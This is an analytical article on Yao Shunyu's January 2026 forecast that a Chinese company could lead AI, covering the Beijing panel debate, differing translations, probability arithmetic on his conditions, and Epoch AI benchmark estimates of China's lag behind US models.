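# Yao Shunyu's January 2026 forecast that a Chinese company could lead AI, and its conditions

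## Who is Yao Shunyu, and where did he speak?

On 10 January 2026 Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company would quite probably lead the world in AI within three to five years. He attached conditions: a breakthrough in lithography (the chipmaking step that prints circuit patterns on silicon), a domestic business market that pays for AI or success in foreign markets, and more people willing to take research risks.

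Yao had held the Tencent job for less than a month. Before that he worked at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The moderator in Beijing asked him the question first, noting that he knew both Silicon Valley and China.

### From Tsinghua to Princeton

Yao comes from Hefei in eastern China. He graduated in 2019 from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he belonged to the Yao Class, an elite computer science programme founded by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. He then went to Princeton for a doctorate. According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he chose to study GPT-2, an OpenAI model that generates text, when the field was dominated by BERT, a Google model better suited to analysing text.

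In August 2024, Yao wrote on his homepage, "I study agents." An agent, in this sense, is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as write. It might search the web, run code or click through a shopping site, and it uses the results to choose its next step.

His best-known contribution is a method called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Until 2022, researchers had mostly worked on those two abilities separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it cannot look anything up, so a fact it invents early on can cause errors in later steps. Other systems had models issue commands without writing a plan. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches. They compared the result to a cook who thinks of using soy sauce when there is no salt, and who looks up how to make dough when they don't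 know.

At each step, an agent has a context, the record of what it has observed and done so far, and picks an action from a set A of things it can do in its environment. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but its text joins the context, so later steps can build on it. Given a factual question, the model writes a thought about what to look up, issues a search command, and receives the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. It then writes another thought about what those sentences establish, and continues until it issues a command to finish with an answer.

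For its main results, the team used Google's PaLM-540B without further training, giving it between one and six worked examples and letting it continue in the same format. In a text game about household chores, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an older agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task reached 37%. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought. In a sample of failures that the team checked by hand, made-up information accounted for 56% of those from chain of thought and none of those from ReAct, which more often failed because of bad reasoning or repeated steps.

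*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the team's explanation of these gains. It attributes the performance in tasks like the household game to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problem, not to the alternation of thought and action. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, upset the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for the loop itself, because developers can now train models to follow such a loop and need not rely on a handful of examples. Yao and colleagues had themselves suggested adding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on AI for 3D printing, still presents the prompting method as a general approach.

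### OpenAI and Tencent

Yao joined OpenAI in June 2024 and worked on two of its agents, Operator and deep research. Operator takes actions on a user's behalf, while deep research spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading online sources and then writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists Yao among the core research contributors. OpenAI trained deep research with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, which taught it to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. The ReAct paper had suggested roughly this direction.

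Tencent, which owns WeChat, the app much of China uses to chat, pay and shop, announced Yao's appointment as chief AI scientist on 17 December 2025. In that role he sits in the chief executive's office and reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. He also became head of the departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, for which he reports to Lu Shan, president of the company's Technology Engineering Group. In July 2026, Tencent merged its language-model teams with those working on images, sound and video and put Yao in charge of the combined department, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026).

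Yao Shunyu, who made the Beijing forecast, is easy to confuse with another Shunyu Yao, who also studied at Tsinghua and trains language models. The other Yao trained as a theoretical physicist and has a doctorate from Stanford. He worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, before moving to Google DeepMind.

### The AGI-Next summit

The conference was the AGI-Next Frontier Summit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) names Tsinghua's Beijing Key Laboratory for Foundation Models as the initiator. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which developers build their products. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes the joint hosts as Tsinghua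 and Zhipu, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua in 2019. A Chinese technology account, Cyber Zen Heart, published a transcript of the day, and the newsletter ChinaTalk translated about half of it.

Yao spoke on the closing panel, by video link. Li Guangmi, a technology investor, moderated. The other panellists were there in different capacities:

- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, had convened the event.
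- Lin Junyang was then technical lead for Qwen, the family of models from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba.
- Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, had helped to found federated learning, a way for several institutions to train a model together without pooling their private data.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, gave a talk earlier in the day. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, did not attend, but it was still rare for so many developers of China's leading models to discuss them together in public. They knew one another's work, and both Tang and Lin cited their labs' results on SWE-bench, a test Yao had helped write at Princeton that measures whether a model can resolve real problems reported in software projects.

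Li took the panel through four topics: how AI companies were starting to specialise, where the next big advance in method might come from, what agents would be able to do, and the future of Chinese AI. Yao made the forecast in his answer on Chinese AI.

The Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax had both made strong debuts on the Hong Kong stock exchange the week Yao spoke, with Zhipu raising HK$4.35 billion. In a report that TechCentral carried on 11 January, Reuters saw the listings as a sign of growing confidence in the sector, while the Chinese government was speeding up share sales by AI and chip companies. Yao, a prominent recruit from OpenAI, was making his first public appearance for Tencent, so the audience had not heard his view of the company's chances before.

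### The terms the speakers used

The panellists assumed their audience knew terms such as *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A lab's compute depends on the number and quality of its chips, which are mostly GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. A lab needs compute both to build a model and to answer its users, and whatever it uses to answer users is unavailable for experiments. Tang recalled that a few years earlier, industry in China had ten thousand GPUs where universities had one or none.

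Developers build models in stages. *Pretraining* is the first and largest. The model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples, and picks up language and general knowledge as it does. *Post-training* then makes the model good at particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning. Tang gave an example from his company, Zhipu. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, which could handle many programming jobs, but when users asked it to produce a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu's engineers then gathered many programming environments in which a computer could check whether code worked, and trained the model further on those.

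Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download and run. (The speakers mostly said "open source", which strictly would also mean publishing the code and data behind the model.) The owners of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights private. Lin described how Alibaba came to release one of its smallest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. His team had built it only for internal experiments, and he thought it almost useless to anyone else. A junior colleague persuaded him that many students could not afford the compute to work with a 7-billion-parameter model and would be able to graduate on time if they had the small one. Phone makers later asked for a model between those two sizes.

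*To B* and *To C* are Chinese business shorthand for selling to businesses and selling to consumers. Yao thought businesses could tell when a model improved, while most consumers could not. Most people use ChatGPT as an improved search engine, he said, and don't notice that it has become better at advanced mathematics. For the business case, he imagined an employee with ten tasks a day. A strong model gets eight or nine of them right and a weaker one gets five or six, and since nobody knows in advance which ones it will get wrong, someone has to check them all. He thought this was why many American customers would pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one cost $50 or $20.

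### What Yao had to gain

Whatever Yao's motives, optimism is useful to someone in his job, which bears on how much weight his remarks can carry. In June 2026, he said at a Tencent conference that he wanted to build a lasting organisation in China devoted to AGI, according to Caijing's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026). Hiring researchers and winning budgets for such an organisation is easier if people believe that a Chinese company can come first. Officials take an interest too. When the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province visited Tencent's headquarters in October 2026, Yao sat beside the chief executive, Pony Ma, according to Yang Liang's *马化腾与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈，腾讯首席 AI 科学家姚顺雨露面* (2026). The panel ended with Li appealing for more capital and compute for the Chinese industry. Lin remarked that people were not supposed to pour cold water on things at such an occasion.

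Candour is also useful to Yao. Two of his conditions, better chipmaking machines and paying customers, are largely outside Tencent's control, and naming them lowers what anyone can fairly expect of him. His call for bolder research supports work he might want to fund. Tencent, which came late to large models, also seems to welcome frankness. Yao told the June conference that the company's honesty about its weaknesses was the main reason he had joined. Huang Yu (2026) reported in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* that Yao answered the charge that Tencent had been slow by saying it had taken many detours, which was normal for anyone doing something for the first time. Ma has been blunter, saying that a year earlier the company thought it had boarded the ship, and then found that the ship was leaking.

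Some of what Yao said in Beijing was harder to explain by self-interest. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI, his former employer and a competitor. He also called selling AI to businesses in China "truly difficult", although Tencent's cloud division does exactly that. This second admission hurt his interests less than it seems to, because he had just said Tencent's strengths lie with consumers. His answer about OpenAI had no similar benefit for him, and it deserves more weight than the headline forecast, which nobody can prove wrong before January 2031.

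## What did he predict, and did the other speakers agree?

In his last question, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was "that the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years, and what it would take for China to go from following to leading. Three to five years from the summit is January 2029 to January 2031.

### Yao's answer

Yao went first. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the probability was "actually quite high" and that he was "fairly optimistic". He gave no number, and Li did not press him for one, but later pressed another panellist.

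He began with his reason, saying that when anyone makes a discovery, Chinese teams can reproduce it very quickly and in some areas end up doing it better. He gave manufacturing and electric vehicles as precedents.

He then asked whether China could meet the remaining conditions: making a breakthrough in lithography machines, and solving the compute problem if compute "ultimately becomes the bottleneck". He thought China was already strong in electricity and infrastructure but weak in production capacity, especially lithography, and in the software ecosystem, meaning the programming tools and libraries that make a chip usable. He said fixing these weaknesses would be "a huge help".

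He also said that either China needed a more mature market for selling to business customers, or Chinese companies had to be able to compete abroad. Most AI products for work still came from the United States, he said, because customers there were more willing to pay and the business culture was more supportive. Building such a business solely in China was very difficult, so many teams went overseas.

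Yao called chips and customers structural constraints, but said that people mattered more. He said China had many talented researchers who would eagerly take up anything already shown to work. But it might not have enough people willing to make very risky bets or open a new *paradigm*, by which he meant a basic method that starts a new line of progress, as pretraining did. He attributed this to the economy, the business environment and culture. He said that whether China could lead a new paradigm "may be the core issue", because it was already ahead of the United States in some respects in almost everything else, including business, industrial design and engineering. Business is an odd example, since he had just explained why American companies did better at selling AI to businesses, but he may have meant commercial skill in general.

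Li then asked him about research culture. Yao said American labs might differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, but he did think people in China preferred safer problems. He said pretraining is hard, but once someone had shown it could be done, Chinese teams were confident they could work it out within months. If asked to explore long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training ends), the same people would not know how to start or whether it was possible.

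He blamed this partly on caution and partly on a later start. He said OpenAI started on "these things" in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, and that a shared understanding takes time to build. He also thought China paid too much attention to leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. He praised DeepSeek for caring more about what was right to do and what felt good to use. Claude might not top the programming rankings, he said, but everyone knew it was one of the most usable models.

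### How the answer changed in retelling

ChinaTalk worked from Cyber Zen Heart's transcript. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) used one by Quantum Bit, another Chinese technology outlet, and Geopolitechs published a third, more condensed English version. Yao makes the same points in the same order in all three, but more strongly in some than in others.

Yao calls the odds of a Chinese company leading AI "quite high" in both the ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn translations, while Geopolitechs describes him as "very optimistic" and a Chinese lead as "highly likely". The milder wording is probably closer to what he said, because two translations from different transcripts agree on it.

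The versions also differ on the conditions, which matters more to the argument. In the Geopolitechs version, Yao says that to truly lead, "we must overcome key hurdles". In the other two, he says only that solving the chip problem would be a big help. Geopolitechs also leaves the software ecosystem out of his answer. Someone who read only that version would think Yao had set requirements, but the fuller translations make at least the first of them sound more like a wish.

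Three sources report Yao's remark about paradigms differently. ChinaTalk uses "core issue", Wallstreetcn uses "the only issue", and Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, uses "in some sense, the one key problem". "Core" seems the better choice because Yao had just described two constraints, and he would have been withdrawing them if he had literally meant the only issue.

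Some news reports weakened Yao's forecast or left out part of his view. The Reuters story that TechCentral carried kept the forecast intact, as "a high likelihood", and fairly called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle, but it omitted Yao's view that risk-taking mattered more. Yu (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, kept that view but weakened the forecast to say that a Chinese company could "join the global top tier", which might describe a company in fifth place. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* described three to five years as a realistic time for China to "catch up", which is also a weaker claim than leading.

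Some outlets attributed Lin Junyang's low estimate to Tencent as well, although Yao, who was at the same event for Tencent, had just said something close to the opposite. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) listed Tencent among the companies whose officials saw only a slim chance of catching up. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributed Lin's estimate of less than 20% to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that peers at Tencent reportedly held similar views.

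### Which conditions does the forecast need?

A company can stay close behind the leader by copying quickly. To get ahead, it has to either invent the next method itself or push a method that others invented further than they do, which is roughly what Yao thinks China did with electric vehicles.

Pushing a known method further takes a lot of compute. Earlier on the panel, Yao had said that AI for businesses kept getting more useful with little radical innovation, as developers scaled up pretraining and did careful post-training on real tasks. If he is right, a company could build the best model without a new paradigm, but not without enough chips. Compute would then be necessary and bold research only helpful, the reverse of how Yao ranked them.

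Chinese lithography is only one source of compute, though. A company might also buy foreign chips, rent data centres abroad, or train good models with less compute. So it matters that Yao asked for a breakthrough only if compute turned out to be the limit. Likewise, a better software ecosystem would help a lab that relies on Chinese chips much more than one that can get Nvidia chips, which already have mature software.

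The business market looks even less essential. Yao himself offered success abroad as a substitute. Tencent also earns enough from games and advertising to pay for AI research for some years, whether or not Chinese businesses buy the results. A start-up such as Zhipu doesn't have that income. But Li asked about the single most advanced company, so the forecast would come true if just one Chinese company took the lead, and that could be a rich one such as Tencent.

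Inventing the next method requires people who will take risks. On this point, Yao's forecast has to be consistent with his earlier answer that OpenAI was the company most likely to lead if a new paradigm emerged in 2027, even though commercialisation had made it less innovative.

The two answers can both be right. If OpenAI opened a new paradigm in 2027, Chinese companies would have three to four years to copy and improve on it before Li's window closed. Yao also doubted that the next paradigm would arrive all at once. The leading candidate was self-learning, in which an AI system improves through its own experience, and he thought this change was gradual and had already begun. He said that Cursor, a coding tool, was retraining on its users' data every few hours, and that Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. If the change is gradual, whoever starts it may never get far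 ahead. Either explanation would keep the forecast plausible, but would also make bold research less necessary than Yao said it was.

The likelihood of a Chinese lead depends heavily on whether all three conditions are necessary. Yao gave no numbers, but suppose for illustration that better lithography, a paying market and enough risk-taking each have an independent 60% chance of coming about in time. The chance of getting all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%. If a Chinese lead requires all three, its chance is at most that, which few people would call "quite high". It could be lower, because American companies could stay ahead even if China met every condition.

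Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|
| All three necessary, 60% each, independent | 22% |
| Two necessary and the third dispensable, 60% each, independent | 36% |
| All three necessary, 60% each, always succeeding or failing together | 60% |
| Any two of the three enough, 60% each, independent | 65% |
| All three necessary, 89% each, independent | 70% |

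The conditions probably affect one another. More and better chips would make AI cheaper to run, which should attract customers. Their revenue would pay for more chips and for research that might fail. Links like these raise the chance of meeting all the conditions, but that chance cannot exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. Yao's market condition is also easier to meet because either a strong home market or success abroad would satisfy it. If each had a 40% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

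Suppose instead that Yao meant an overall chance of 60%, and that the chance of meeting all three conditions really was 22%. Even if meeting them guaranteed the lead, a Chinese company that missed at least one would still need about a 49% chance of leading for the overall chance to reach 60%, so they would not strictly be conditions. The most charitable reading is that Yao thought a Chinese lead was fairly likely anyway and was listing what would make it likelier. The two fuller translations allow this reading, but it makes the forecast bolder than the headline version, in which the lead depends on the conditions.

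### What would count as leading?

ChinaTalk translates Li's phrase as "most advanced". Geopolitechs and Wallstreetcn report that he asked about the world's "leading" AI company, and "leading" could mean several things.

The plainest meaning of leading is having the best model, which is also the closest to "most advanced". Yao himself gave a reason why a fast copier would find this standard hard to meet. He expected the difference between the strongest models and slightly weaker ones to become more pronounced in business use, where customers want the best, so coming a close second would be worth less each year.

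A company could also lead in revenue, which depends more on customers than on lithography. A better model helps, but so does deploying an existing model well. According to Geopolitechs, Yao said that better deployment could bring ten or even a hundred times the return without a smarter model. Yu reports that Yao was drawing on his experience as an intern at Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers.

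Leading could also mean having the most users. Yao thought that the number of people who use a consumer product each day often had nothing to do with how intelligent its model was. If someone asked what to eat today, he said, a stronger model would barely improve the answer, but it would help a great deal to know that the weather was cold, which neighbourhood the user was in, what their spouse liked and what they had talked about last week. He imagined people forwarding their WeChat conversations to Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, to supply this information. Tencent could plausibly lead in this sense with a model that was only good. Chinese companies already lead by one measure of use among developers. Liu notes that in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama, from the American company Meta, as the most-downloaded open model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

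Finally, a company could lead by being first to a new paradigm. Yao called this the core issue, and he expected OpenAI to be first.

His answer moves between these meanings without saying so. Electric vehicles are a precedent for making and selling a product well. Lithography matters mainly for model quality, the To B market for revenue, and risk-taking for new paradigms. "Quite high" is easiest to believe if he means the widest use and hardest if he means a new paradigm. If he means the best model, which Li seems to have asked about, the odds depend mostly on compute, which the next speaker discussed.

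### Lin Junyang's 20%

Lin, who led the technical work on Qwen, was much less hopeful. He said the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He was at least as concerned about how each side used it. OpenAI and other American companies were putting a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba needed most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments.

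This makes the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Lin gave no breakdown, but suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 and needs 8 to serve its customers. The American lab has ten times as much compute in total, but 25 times as much for research, with 50 units to the Chinese lab's 2.

Reuters reports Lin as saying that Chinese labs are "relatively strapped for cash", while ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn both have "relatively constrained". The rest of his sentence is about compute, so "constrained" fits better. It also implies a harder problem, because a company can raise money, but that does not help much if nobody is allowed to sell it chips.

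Lin did see an advantage in scarcity. He said poor labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while rich labs have little reason to and waste GPUs on training runs that turn out to be useless. He wondered whether Chinese companies might go further and design the next model and the next chip together.

Alibaba had missed one chance to do this. A chip took three years to produce, so in 2021 its chip team asked Lin whether models would still be Transformers (the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models) in three years, and whether they would still handle images as well as text. Lin answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Neither side understood the other, and nothing came of it. Five years later he was still there, and the models were still Transformers that handled images. He said he deeply regretted not pushing harder.

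Lin largely agreed with Yao about risk-taking, but used the example of electric cars differently. Yao had cited them as something China took up and improved. Lin recalled that wealthy people were still willing to put money into the early American ones despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. He didn't believe that rich people in China would have done the same. Taken together, the two accounts suggest that Americans paid for the risky early stage and Chinese companies later became very good at making the cars. That history supports Yao's optimism if leading means selling the most, but weakens it if leading means being first. Lin thought younger Chinese researchers were growing bolder and that this might produce real innovation, though the probability was not very large.

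Li asked him for a number, and Lin said 20%, adding that this was already very optimistic. According to Geopolitechs, his reason was America's "historical head start". All three translations give 20% or "about 20%", but Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder and OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* also put the figure below 20%.

More importantly, Lin and Yao may have been answering different questions. Wallstreetcn's summary treats Lin's 20% as the chance of China leading a *new* paradigm, and says the industry agrees that China has a high chance of winning under existing ones. Business Today, following Bloomberg, reports it as the odds of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". If these accounts are right, Lin and Yao hardly disagree.

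Lin was answering the same question as Yao, and his 20% conflicts with Yao's "quite high". In ChinaTalk's translation, Li restates the question before Lin answers, asking for the probability that the leading AI company will be Chinese in three to five years. Wallstreetcn's text omits this exchange, so the 20% comes straight after Lin's remark about innovation and appears to refer to it.

Lin and Yao mostly agreed on the facts. Both saw compute as a possible bottleneck and thought China was short of people who take risks. Lin connected the two: if serving customers uses up the chips, even a bold researcher has nothing to experiment with, so the shortage of compute helps cause the shortage of new ideas. Yao had attributed the caution to culture, the economy and the short time Chinese labs had been doing this work, without mentioning compute. If Lin is right, a greater willingness to take risks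 will not be enough to fix the shortage of new ideas.

Lin may have dwelt on scarcity to influence Chinese policy. Semafor reported one analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Washington had approved the sale, but China had not yet officially let the chips in. Semafor offers no evidence for the suggestion. All the companies on the panel wanted more chips, including Tencent, so Yao would have had the same motive, but he was still optimistic.

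### Yang Qiang and Tang Jie

Neither of the two professors gave a number. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet. The internet began in the United States, but China quickly took it up and produced applications, such as WeChat, that he ranked among the best in the world. He expected the same with AI, especially in consumer products, where many people can try many ideas.

Yang was more cautious about selling to businesses, for the same reasons as Yao: willingness to pay and corporate culture. He thought both were changing and recommended that Chinese companies study Palantir, an American software company. Palantir builds a structured description of a customer's operations, which it calls an ontology, and sends engineers to adapt general AI tools to it. Yang expected Chinese firms to develop something similar and catch up quickly in this market too.

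Yang's view is the closest to Yao's, though it supports a narrower claim. WeChat is evidence that Chinese companies can build excellent products on technology developed elsewhere, but it doesn't indicate who will build the most advanced version of that technology. Yang was mainly confident about the use of AI, so someone could fully agree with him and still accept Lin's 20% estimate.

Tang Jie had given his warning in a talk before the panel. He said that Zhipu and other Chinese companies had released many open models, and that some people might conclude China had overtaken the United States. He thought the gap "might still be widening", because most American models were closed and the success of open models was weak evidence about closed ones. Geopolitechs reports him as saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed". ChinaTalk's fuller text contains both statements, so he seems to have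 been sure that the gap had not closed as people imagined and to have suspected that it was growing. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributed a similar warning to the speakers in general.

On the panel, Tang repeated that there was a gap in research, especially between corporate labs, but then became more hopeful. He thought China now had a group of clever young people who dared to do very risky things, such as Yao and Lin. Yao had said there might not be enough such people, which differs from Tang's view in emphasis but doesn't contradict it. Tang also thought the government could help with Lin's complaint about where the effort goes by improving the business environment, so that people like Lin would spend less time on delivery and more on new ideas.

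Tang had a further reason for hope that Yao did not mention. He thought that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns. A developer might expand its training data from 30 to 100 terabytes, spend one or two billion on it and gain very little. He proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment, and was sure that the search for efficiency would produce a new paradigm during 2026. He hoped Zhipu would find it, but admitted that it might not. If Tang was right about diminishing returns, America's advantage in compute would matter less than Lin feared. Lin did not think that every method had reached diminishing returns. In Geopolitechs' version, he said that reinforcement learning was still at an early stage and that nobody had fully scaled it up, which would leave the side with more chips much to gain.

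The sharpest disagreement with Yao is over whether the gap between Chinese and American labs is growing. Yao is optimistic because Chinese teams reproduce each advance quickly, while Tang sees the gap widening. Both could be right. If, for example, Chinese labs always matched an American advance six months later, and each advance were bigger than the last, the difference in ability would grow even though the delay stayed the same. For a Chinese company to take the lead, however, the delay would have to disappear.

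## How quickly do Chinese labs catch up with American models?

Yao claimed that Chinese teams quickly reproduce any discovery, and test scores and release dates largely support him. From late 2025 to mid-2026, each model that set a new record among Chinese models matched a score that an American model had reached four to eight months earlier. But no Chinese model has ever ranked first on the index that Epoch AI, an American research group, compiles from many tests.

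### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. China's lag is the number of months since an American model first scored at least as high as the best Chinese model.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind at release. The lag grows each day until a better Chinese model appears, so it is smallest on release day.

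Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It measured the lag on every day and averaged the results, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The maximum came in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. The German broadcaster DW has described China as up to five years behind until recently, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

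There is also a shortcut, which is to divide the gap in points by the speed at which the best score rises. Since September 2024 that has been about 14 points a year. When Kimi K3 came out, the best American model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5:

(162.5 − 157.3) ÷ 14 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months

This agrees with the observed lag. In November 2026 the two methods came apart. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a record score of 174. The best Chinese score in Epoch's data of 1 September was still Kimi K3's:

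(174 − 157.3) ÷ 14 = 1.19 years, or about 14 months

Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro's release gives a lag of only about eight months. American models gained more than 15 points in that time, a rate of nearly 23 a year. Dividing the gap by 14 gives a longer figure because it estimates how long the gap would take to close at the old pace, not how long American labs took to open it. The observed lag is the better measure of how late China is, while the gap in points better measures how much work is left.

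Neither is very precise. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, Kimi K3's lag at release could have been anywhere from about three to seven months. Epoch also revises scores as it adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2's score, for example, rose from 144.6 in the December 2025 data to 146.5 by September 2026.

### Has the lag shrunk since January 2026?

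The table lists each Chinese model that set a Chinese record on Epoch's index between December 2025 and August 2026. The lags are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
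| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.8 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

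The lag shrank in the first half of the year, then grew again. On the day Yao spoke, the best Chinese model was almost nine months behind (seven, with Epoch's one-point allowance). The lag was 4.4 months in mid-July and about eight months by 9 November. The gap in points went from 8.6 in January to about 5 in July and nearly 17 in November. The lag therefore ended the year roughly where it began, while the difference in ability about doubled, as Tang Jie had suspected might be happening.

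The November figures probably overstate China's lag somewhat, because they leave out Chinese models released after mid-August. A Chinese model scoring 161 would have cut the lag to about six and a half months. One candidate is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released in August. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills, at the level American models had reached six to seven months earlier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

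The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reaches similar numbers with its own tests. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best public American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has some interest in an American lead, but Epoch's scores put the same model 8.5 months behind. The estimated gap depends more on which model is tested than on who tests it. Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, did better on Epoch's index and was only five months behind.

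The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes models' scores, but not how many months one model trails another. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, including scientific questions, office work and coding. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scores 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and the American model Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to O'Shei's (2026) *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. Some of that difference comes from spending more on each answer. To complete the tests, Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens (fragments of words) at $40 per million, and GLM-5.3 wrote 170 million at $4.40 per million. The output therefore cost about $11,000 for Fable 5.2 and $750 for GLM-5.3.

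Several widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gave about 3%. A percentage difference in scores is a poor guide to how far apart two models are, especially near the top of a test. If one model gets 97 answers in 100 right and another gets 94, their scores are about 3% apart, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. By Yao's account, business customers pay to avoid mistakes.

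### What the scores miss

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot released scores for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scores slightly below Opus 4.8 and almost four points below GPT-5.6 Sol. This could have happened without Moonshot cheating, because a lab naturally trains for the tests it cares about and then reports those.

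A model can also be excellent at something narrow. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web-page design. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributed the win to GLM-5.2's use of templates. We can infer little from this result about how well the model does other work.

Chinese models do worse on long tasks, where good results are harder to fake. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, the model performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Because these results differ, UK AISI gives GLM-5.2's lag as a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. But UK AISI and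 CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and found it significantly below the newest American models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

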